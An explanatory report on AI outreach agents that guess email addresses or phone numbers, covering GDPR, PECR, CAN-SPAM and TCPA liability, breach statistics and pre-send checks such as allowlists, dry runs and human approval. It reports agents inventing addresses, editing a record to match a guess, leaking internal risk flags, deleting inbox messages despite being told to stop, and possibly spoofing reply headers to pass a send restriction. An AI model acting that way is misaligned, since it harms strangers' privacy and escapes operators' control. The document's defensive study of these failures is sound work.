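The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) are separate UK rules that cover electronic marketing. A business generally needs consent to send marketing email to an individual, unless that person is an existing customer who had a chance to refuse. This rule doesn't protect companies, though sole traders and some partnerships count as individuals. EU countries have their own versions, and some also protect business recipients.

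Whether a cold pitch is legal in the UK can therefore depend on a fact that a guessing agent doesn't have. Under PECR, a pitch to dana.whitlock@harrowtools.example needs no consent if Harrow Tools is a limited company, but the same pitch to a guessed Gmail address does. Freelancers are a particular risk, and BuzzStream's test found some journalists with Gmail addresses.

According to *Cyber Security*, a summary of recent changes by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the maximum PECR fine has risen from £500,000 to the higher of £17.5 million and 4% of a firm's worldwide turnover. Since 19 June 2026, organisations in the UK have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days, so an agent that handles its own inbox has to recognise an annoyed reply from Reyes as a complaint and pass it on.

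### Who is responsible

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is Calder. A company that runs the agent for Calder is normally a processor, which acts on Calder's instructions and must report any breach to Calder without undue delay. A data vendor that supplied the address from its own database would probably be a separate controller for that database.

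The agent has no legal personality, so it can't be either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The case concerned bad advice to a customer, and a provincial small-claims tribunal sets no precedent for Europe, but a European court would have little reason to treat Calder's agent differently.

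Calder can't avoid responsibility by showing that nobody told the agent to guess. Joanna Sutton, a lawyer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Employee Data Breaches Surge to Seven-Year High*, warns that an organisation may be liable for an employee's accidental breach if its policies are outdated or it hasn't trained its staff. For an agent, the nearest equivalents of policies and training are its instructions and the limits on its tools.

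Compensation is harder to predict. Slaughter and May discuss *Farley v Paymaster*, in which a pension administrator posted more than 400 benefit statements to out-of-date addresses, and more than 100 came back. Its database held both the old and the new addresses, but a computer fault printed the old ones. In considering whether the scheme members' fears of misuse were well founded, the Court of Appeal thought the chance of anyone opening such a letter was remote, because the envelopes were marked private and confidential and most people return, keep or throw away other people's post.

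An email has no envelope, so Reyes sees the subject line and probably the first words before he can tell that the message isn't for him, and he may have to open it to find out. Calder could therefore rely less on the court's reasoning, although a quotation for catalogue software contains little that a stranger could misuse.

### The 72-hour limit

UK law defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to, among other things, the accidental or unlawful disclosure of personal data. Financial Reporter's *Finance sector most affected by GDPR data breaches* gives an email to the wrong recipient as an example. Calder's duties after such a breach run in this order:

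1. Record what happened, whether or not it was serious.
2. Try to limit the damage. LegalVision, a law firm, advises trying to recall the email and contacting the recipient.
3. Assess the risk to the people whose data the message contained.
4. Report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put those people at risk.
5. Tell the people themselves if the risk to them is high.

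What this means for Calder depends on where the guess landed.

| Where the guess landed | Who could read the quotation | Likely duties |
|---|---|---|
| The server refused the address | nobody, because the refusal comes before the text | correct the record |
| The other Dana Whitlock at Harrow Tools | a colleague | record the breach and ask her to delete the email; probably no report |
| Tom Reyes at another firm | a stranger | the same, and report unless the risk is unlikely |
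| An accept-all domain, with no reply | unknown | treat as a possible disclosure and assess the risk |

A misdirected quotation containing one mobile number would seldom justify a report to the regulator. If Calder sold health insurance and the quotation listed Whitlock's medical conditions, it would almost certainly have to report the breach and tell her. Slaughter and May also compare a misdirected marketing email with the disclosure of a person's medical details.

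Under guidance from the European regulators, Calder becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. With a guessed address, that often takes a reply from the stranger, because a message delivered to the wrong person produces no error. Suppose Reyes replies "wrong person" at 6 pm on a Friday, but only the agent reads the inbox until a human checks it on Tuesday. If the agent's receipt of the reply counts as Calder's awareness, the 72-hour limit expired at 6 pm on Monday. Calder would have a weak argument that it wasn't aware until a person knew, because under the same guidance organisations should have measures for detecting breaches quickly, and Calder chose to leave the inbox to an agent.

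### How often people send data to the wrong recipient

Misdirected email was already a leading cause of reported data breaches before AI agents sent any email. It was the most common kind of incident that organisations reported to the ICO in October to December 2024, at 21% of the total, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). In the first quarter of 2024, it made up 18% of 2,970 incidents, according to the law firm Chubb Bulleid. Beyond Encryption, which sells secure email, puts the number of misdirected email incidents that quarter at 539.

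Totals for 2026 are much higher. *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026) gives a total of 4,604 incidents between July and September, a quarterly record, of which 1,371 were cyber incidents. These provisional figures don't separate out misdirected email, but if its share were still 21%, it would account for about 970 incidents. This estimate is rough but reasonable, because non-cyber incidents made up 70% of the total, close to the 73% of early 2024.

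Other regulators also report many breaches caused by messages sent to the wrong recipient. Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report* (2026) reports 6,521 valid breach notifications in Ireland in 2025, almost half of which involved correspondence, including letters, sent to the wrong recipient. In Guernsey, emails to incorrect recipients were again the most common type of breach in the second quarter of 2026, according to ODPA's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026* (2026).

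None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody counts the emails that reached the right person. The data also include only incidents that organisations discovered and reported (ICO, 2024). An agent's misdirected email would presumably fall into the same category as a clerk's, so the data can't show how many mistakes software made.

Osterman Research blames people's misaddressed emails on type-ahead addressing, in which the mail program suggests earlier recipients as the user types. A wrong suggestion is usually a real mailbox, so the message arrives, whereas many addresses guessed by an agent match no mailbox and bounce. A hundred bad guesses may therefore disclose less information than a hundred wrong selections, although an agent can make that many bad guesses in an afternoon.

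Organisations often miss the reporting deadline. According to Beyond Encryption, 42% of reports in 2023 were late, and Chubb Bulleid found that 62% of reports in early 2024 were on time. Some reports counted as late may have been on time, because the ICO enters midnight as the time of discovery when an organisation gives only a date.

The ICO issues few fines compared with the number of breach reports it receives. It received 17,431 reports in 2025/26, up from 12,412 the year before, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*. That year it issued eight penalty notices under the UK GDPR, totalling £32.4 million, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. Several of the largest followed cyber-attacks or failures to protect children's data. A firm like Calder would be far more likely to receive advice than a fine.

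### Generated addresses under CAN-SPAM

In the United States, a business may email a stranger without consent, but the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 regulates the message. GovInfo's *Prohibition against predatory and abusive commercial e-mail*, the official text of the relevant sections, lists the sender's duties in section 7704(a). The sender must use accurate header information and an honest subject line, identify the email as an advertisement, and include a postal address and a working way to opt out.

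Subsection (b) deals with guessing. It covers an address that the sender obtained through an automated means that "generates possible electronic mail addresses by combining names, letters, or numbers into numerous permutations". The sender violates it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The message is commercial and already breaks one of the rules in subsection (a).
- An automated tool generated the address in this way. (Harvesting addresses from a website that has promised not to share them is an alternative condition.)
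- The sender knew this, or the circumstances made it plain.

A guessed address therefore doesn't make a lawful email unlawful. If Calder's quotation includes a postal address, an opt-out and the other required items, it complies with section 7704 however the agent got the recipient's address. If the postal address is missing, guessing the recipient's address can make the violation an aggravated one. The Act probably wouldn't have covered the 300 emails from AI Village's agents, since a free puzzle game and a free benefits tool are hardly commercial products.

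One guess per person may or may not count as "numerous permutations". The provision's heading refers to "dictionary attacks", in which a spammer tries huge numbers of names at a domain in the hope that some exist, and guessing a single dana.whitlock address looks quite different. However, the provision's wording describes the tool and sets no minimum number of guesses per recipient. A program that combines the names of 5,000 prospects with their employers' domains has produced a great many combinations of names, even if it makes only one for each prospect.

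The narrower reading seems better, because a permutation rearranges the same items, and one address for one person rearranges nothing. EmailVerify.io's address finder, which generates up to 25 combinations of a name, is much closer to what the provision describes. Emailing only the combination that passes a mailbox check would not obviously help the sender, who would still have obtained the address from a tool that generates permutations. Axiom's two candidates, info@ and contact@, probably fall outside the provision, because they come from a short list of common words.

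The flag that Axiom's program put on guessed addresses would be evidence of knowledge in a CAN-SPAM case, but it also helps to show that the firm kept accurate records under the GDPR. An operator who drops the flag to avoid creating that evidence makes accuracy harder to show, and may still meet CAN-SPAM's knowledge condition, which also covers knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply.

Someone who only supplies the addresses can also be liable if they help to send an unlawful message and know how the addresses were obtained. This could include the vendor of a guessing tool, although a vendor with many customers will seldom know that a particular customer's emails break the rules.

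An internet provider can recover up to $25 per email for most violations and up to $100 for a false header, according to Justia's copy of the statute. A court may triple the award if the sender also committed an aggravated violation, as GovInfo sets out. Damages for 1,000 emails without a postal address could therefore reach $25,000, or $75,000 if the agent had generated the addresses by permutation. The court may also consider whether the sender had reasonable procedures to prevent violations. vLex's *§ 9.05 CAN-SPAM Act* lists states and internet providers among those who can recover damages. The Act gives Reyes, as an ordinary recipient, no claim of his own.

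Reyes can still opt out, because the Act treats whoever uses the mailbox as the recipient. Calder then has 10 business days to stop. Suppose the agent removes dana.whitlock@ from its list, concludes it still lacks Whitlock's address, and three weeks later tries d.whitlock@ at the same wrong domain. The server accepts that message too and delivers it to Reyes. Calder has now emailed someone who opted out, because its list treats the two addresses as belonging to different people.

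### Automated calls and reassigned numbers

American rules are stricter when the agent makes phone calls. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a caller needs the called party's prior consent to call a mobile number with an artificial or prerecorded voice, except in an emergency. In February 2024 the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, federal trial courts have been free to disagree with the FCC's interpretation, but it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice isn't artificial.

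Whitlock's consent to be called doesn't cover anyone else. In *Soppet v. Enhanced Recovery Company* (2012), debt collectors had called mobile numbers whose previous owners had given consent, and a federal appeals court held that the consent had to come from the current subscriber. If Calder's agent mistypes or invents one digit of Whitlock's mobile number, it calls someone who hasn't consented. That person can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing.

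According to FCC figures, about 80% of the numbers that mobile carriers hold belong to subscribers. If an agent called 100 invented mobile numbers from those blocks, it would reach about 80 lines, which could lead to $40,000 in damages at the basic rate of $500 per call. For 100 guessed emails that broke CAN-SPAM, the ordinary maximum would be $2,500, and the recipients would get none of it.

This consent rule mainly protects mobile and residential lines, so an agent calling an office landline, such as Harrow Tools' switchboard, may face few federal limits. If the agent guesses the number wrong, however, the call may reach a protected mobile phone.

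The FCC has set up a database for checking old contact lists. A caller enters a phone number and the date on which it last had consent, and the database shows whether a carrier has permanently disconnected the number since then. A caller who relied on a wrong answer from the database has a defence. This helps an agent that dials a contact's old number from existing records, but not one that invents a number, because it has no date of consent to enter.

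In 2024 the FCC fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million over calls to New Hampshire voters that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice. The fine was for falsified caller ID, and a person had planned the calls, so the case doesn't settle how the FCC would treat an agent that chose a wrong number by itself.

### When every address is right

Some misdirected messages involve no guessing. According to a July 2026 report, ChatGPT put three lawyers whom its user had asked for quotes into one email thread. The user wanted to reach all three, but the lawyers should not have been able to see one another. Each could learn who else was competing for the work, and any lawyer who sent a quote to the whole thread would have revealed the price to rivals.

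The GDPR would probably not apply to the user, because it exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, but organisations have no such exemption. Professional Security's *Met reprimanded over data protection* describes a similar mistake by an officer of London's Metropolitan Police. The officer emailed 18 people linked to the UK Parliament, who had been targeted with WhatsApp messages, about a change to the suspect's bail date. All their addresses were in the "To" field, so they could see who the others were.

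The recipient list in effect identified people as victims, although the body of the email didn't. The ICO reprimanded the force over this and another disclosure, and ordered it to improve its data protection training.

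## Checks on recipients before a message is sent

An operator can put a check between an agent's tool call and the mail server to reject the message, hold it for a person to review, or take the choice of address away from the model. Companies that sell email and automation software recommend several such checks, but they are describing their own products and give no figures for how many wrong recipients the checks stop. Independent researchers have tested similar checks, mostly in simulations and on tasks other than outreach.

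### Lists of permitted recipients

A program can compare every recipient with a list of permitted addresses or domains and refuse any that aren't on it. Nylas, which sells software that connects programs to mailboxes, publishes sample code that checks the domain of each address in the "To", "Cc" and "Bcc" fields and rejects the whole message if any domain isn't on the list. An empty list therefore blocks everything. But AgentMail, a mail service for agents, enforces a list of permitted recipients only once it has an entry, according to its *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* If a program fails to load any of a firm's customers into the list, the agent can apparently write to anyone.

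Such a list would have blocked nearly all the invented addresses in AI Village, but also the correct ones, because no charity or games journalist would have been on it. Outreach by definition goes to new people, so a fixed list blocks the task. For sales tools that email any prospect, Nylas suggests dropping the domain check and relying on a cap on volume, human approval and monitoring for unusual recipients. Mailtrap's *Ability to allowlist recipient domains to prevent potential abuse* (2026) describes a list of up to 20 domains and recommends it for mail within a company.

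A list of permitted domains also can't show whether an address belongs to the right person within a firm. With harrowtools.example on its list, Calder's agent could still send Dana Whitlock's quotation to someone with the same name in the warehouse. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, simulated 15 cases in which an agent chose the wrong recipient from trusted company records, such as the legal team when the user had asked for "my manager". A simplified copy of a published check, which used a list of permitted domains, let all 15 through. The same check stopped 19 of 20 attacks in another set, where the wrong values came from outside text.

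Lists of blocked recipients suit outreach better than lists of approved ones, because they still allow messages to new prospects. Nylas lets staff who aren't engineers update a list of blocked domains. After Tom Reyes opted out, Calder could block his whole domain, which would also stop messages to guessed addresses there, such as d.whitlock@.

### Choosing a contact by record

Zapier's help page for its AI agents, *agent fills out action fields incorrectly*, lists guessed field values as one cause of errors such as a wrong email address. The remedy is to change the field's setting from "Let agent decide" to a specific value. A fixed value works when every message goes to the same inbox, but outreach messages go to different recipients.

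An operator can get a similar effect by giving the model a send tool that takes a contact record instead of an address. To write to Whitlock, the model would search the customer database and pass on her record number, and the software would fetch the address. The model could still invent a record number. If records are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an invented number may well belong to another customer, as with mobile numbers. If records have long random identifiers, an invented one would match nothing and the call would fail.

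An agent with access to a contact database can still guess an address if the send tool lets it type one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. In a few runs of one task, agents sending welcome emails to new employees assumed an address instead of looking it up in the database. One employee's address ended in angsanacapital.com, but agents used angsana.com six times, and angsana.capital and angbanacapital.com once each. A send tool that accepted only database records, not typed addresses, would have prevented all eight errors.

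Ordinary mail tools catch only the most obvious mistakes. In an example from *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent typed people's names into the recipient field, received an "Invalid email address" error, and then looked the people up. It drew a guideline from the failure: search the contacts first, then confirm that each address contains an "@" and a domain, though a guessed address would pass that format check.

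An agent that selects recipients from existing records repeats any errors in them. Dana Whitlock's record may hold an old address or one that a data vendor inferred. The agent may also pick the wrong Dana Whitlock. If it can edit records, it can save a guess and then select it, much as the agent in the simulated software firm renamed a colleague to match the person it couldn't find.

For replies, Nylas recommends taking the recipients from the message being answered and letting the model write only the text. Outreach has no earlier message to take them from, so somebody must first create a record for each prospect.

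### A required source for every address

When an agent creates contact records itself, the tool for adding a contact can require a source for each address. The labels in *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training data on tool use, would work for this. The model labels each value in a tool call as coming from the user, an earlier tool result or the model itself. For the first two, it must also identify the turn where the value appeared. An outreach tool could refuse any address labelled as coming from the model.

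Software should then look for the address in the cited result, since a model can mislabel its own guess. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four automatic judges on whether the values in tool calls were correct, including values whose origin had dropped out of the judges' view. On those values, the judges scored between 40 and 49 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When shown the step each value came from, all four scored above 98. An exact text search would take less computing than a judge, but it would wrongly reject an address that a page shows with "[at]" in place of "@".

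This check would have stopped Cipher's first nine emails and the info@ addresses that Axiom's program built, which Axiom only flagged as guesses. It would have passed johndoe@email.com and Rob Pike's address, because both appeared on real pages.

Ameur and colleagues tested 50 cases in which a trustworthy source supplied the wrong recipient, meeting participant, file path or web address. A check on sources alone let all 50 wrong values through. A stricter rule, that the value must appear word for word in the user's request, blocked all 50. But it also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, because the user had written something like "my manager" instead of the exact value. The rule would reject nearly all outreach messages, since users rarely supply the addresses.

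The researchers' system blocked all 50 wrong values and allowed all 50 legitimate tasks. The researchers gave it a correct interpretation of every request. It also used a handmade directory that links phrases such as "my manager" to addresses, but no such directory exists for strangers.

### What a mailbox check can't establish

A mailbox check would probably have caught most of Cipher's first eight bounces, but it doesn't prevent messages from reaching strangers. In the opening example of 100 made-up guesses, an agent that checked every address and skipped the 20 at accept-all domains would send 32 messages, see no bounces and still reach 4 strangers.

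If a mailbox check had stopped the 48 messages that bounced, messages to strangers would have made up one in eight of those sent instead of one in 25, and the operator would not have seen the bounces that showed the agent was guessing. A failed mailbox check is therefore a good reason to hold a message, but a pass is not enough reason to send one, because the mailbox may belong to a stranger. This also applies to the addresses that GPT-5.5 found with Hunter's lookup tools, because Hunter scored them only by mailbox check.

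### Trial runs

In a trial run, or dry run, the agent writes the message and chooses the recipients but does not send anything. Nylas's sample code returns the recipients to the operator. Nylas recommends at least 14 days of trial runs before an agent goes live, with a person auditing the addresses. It notes that a trial run can catch "a correct domain on the wrong person", which a domain list can't. But the sample code returns only the "To" field, so the operator would not see a wrong address in "Cc" or "Bcc".

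A trial run that listed the recipients would have exposed errors that form a pattern, such as a wellness@ address for each of 60 health organisations. A single plausible guess, such as d.whitlock@, is much harder to spot unless the list also gives the source of each address.

In its guide to sending without human review, Nylas advises operators to compare the agent's choices with a person's across at least 100 messages, and not to go live if the agent would have sent even one wrong message. Passing this test is limited evidence of accuracy, because an agent that gets 3% of recipients wrong has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 messages without an error. At 50 messages a day, that agent would choose about three wrong recipients every two days.

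The trial also tests the agent on people who won't be recipients in next month's campaign. An operator could do a trial run for each campaign, review the addresses and their sources, and save the approved ones as that campaign's permitted list. The sending program should use the saved list, because the agent may choose different addresses if it runs again. Ameur and colleagues' system has a similar safeguard, which stores a fingerprint of each approved call and refuses to run the call if anything in it has changed.

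### Human approval for first contact

A person can judge whether a stranger would welcome a message, so human approval is the only one of these checks that could have stopped the thank-you email to Pike without blocking all outreach. But reviewing takes time, and people approve many messages they shouldn't.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each by a simulated agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Four groups saw different approval screens. The last column is calculated from the median times.

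| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision | Time for 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27 min |
| Exact recipient and other values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 39 min |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 64 min |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 55 min |

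The researchers designed the last screen, and its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. The benefit of giving reviewers more information is clearer. Most of the unsafe actions looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what had happened earlier, as does a guessed address. An approval screen for outreach should therefore show where the address came from.

The times also underestimate how long checks for outreach would take, since nobody in the study had to confirm that an address belonged to a particular person. If that took two minutes per address, checking 100 first contacts would take more than three hours, which would remove much of the time saved by using an agent.

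Reviewers also get worse with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of its coding tool in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Overall, 13.6% caught it, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A wrong address is less conspicuous than a dangerous command. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing approvals with its own automated check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports about agents and files and found 80 in which the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval.

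AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends human review only for high-risk actions, because reviewing everything "produces rubber-stamp approvals". For email, the natural rule is to review only the first message to each person. If a campaign sends each of 100 people one pitch and two follow-ups, this reduces the reviewer's decisions from 300 to 100, which is still one for every prospect.

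The rule also needs a careful definition of "first". *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated agents that asked only about amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session, of which 0.25 came from actions the policy allowed without asking. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly reviewers tire. A similar gap arises in outreach when a message bounces and the agent replaces a known contact's address. The agent should ask again before using the new address, even though the contact is already known.

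Letting users set rules in advance may not protect them better than asking them to approve every action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who wrote their own rules got 10.9 requests for approval on average, compared with 18.0 for those who decided on every action. But they blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved what the agent asked for.

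### A "not found" result

Rejecting a message leaves the agent with an unfinished task and a reason to guess again. A tool can give it a better option by accepting either a contact record or a "not found" result that lists where the agent looked. The model can then fill the field truthfully, and the operator learns which prospects need a person's attention.

Some products partly support checking recipients before a message is sent. Google Cloud offers a workflow step that pauses to ask a user for missing information, and Lindy, which sells AI assistants, lets operators set an "if unknown" condition that alerts a person. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that sorts an agent's actions into ready, waiting and forbidden. A waiting action lacks something it needs, and the agent may try to supply it before the system checks again. If the operator required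 a verified recipient, a message without one would wait. The researchers tested the system against planted instructions, so the results don't show how agents behave when they can't find an address.

An agent that reports a missing contact detail has to report it to someone who can supply it. In Baek and colleagues' test, one agent had to refer a refund to its supervisor, but the company's policy didn't give the supervisor's address. The agent asked the customer for the address twice, then revealed to them the internal risk flags meant only for the supervisor.

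A "not found" option can't help when an agent mistakes a wrong address for the right one. It also works badly with a target like Cipher's ten emails a day, because an honest "not found" then counts as a failure. Operators should count "not found" as a finished task and check a sample of these results, in case the agent has stopped searching properly.

### Instructions and technical limits

Most of these checks can be either an instruction in the agent's prompt or software that the agent can't skip. Zapier's *Add approval steps to your agent's instructions* suggests including an instruction to ask for confirmation before continuing. In an automated Zapier workflow, the customer can instead add a separate step after the agent, in which a reviewer can edit, approve or reject its email. A prompt instruction works only if the agent follows it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to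 "confirm before acting", but the agent then began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when told to.

Instructions can change agents' behavior considerably. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that respond to permission requests on a phone. A one-line reminder to consider whether the task needed the permission substantially reduced unnecessary approvals by the more permissive models. A four-step instruction nearly eliminated them, but the agents then also refused many permissions they needed. Similarly, telling an outreach agent never to guess could make it skip prospects whose addresses it could have found.

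AI Village's agents quickly obeyed the instruction to email only people who had contacted them first. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes a beta feature that enforces nearly the same rule. A customer can block new messages and allow replies, and Nylas refuses the new ones before they leave its servers. Nylas treats a message as a reply if it identifies an earlier message or carries certain headers, so an agent that can write its own headers could probably disguise a new message as a reply. The restriction covers only the Nylas account, so the operator still needs the instruction for any other mailbox the agent could open.

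Nylas advises customers to keep the model out of checks such as recipient lists and volume caps. This is sound advice for checks that software can decide, such as whether a record exists, whether a cited page contains the address, or whether the recipient has opted out. Software can't decide whether a particular stranger would want the message, so an operator has to rely on a reviewer or the agent's judgement. The agents that wrote to Pike and to the charities judged this badly.
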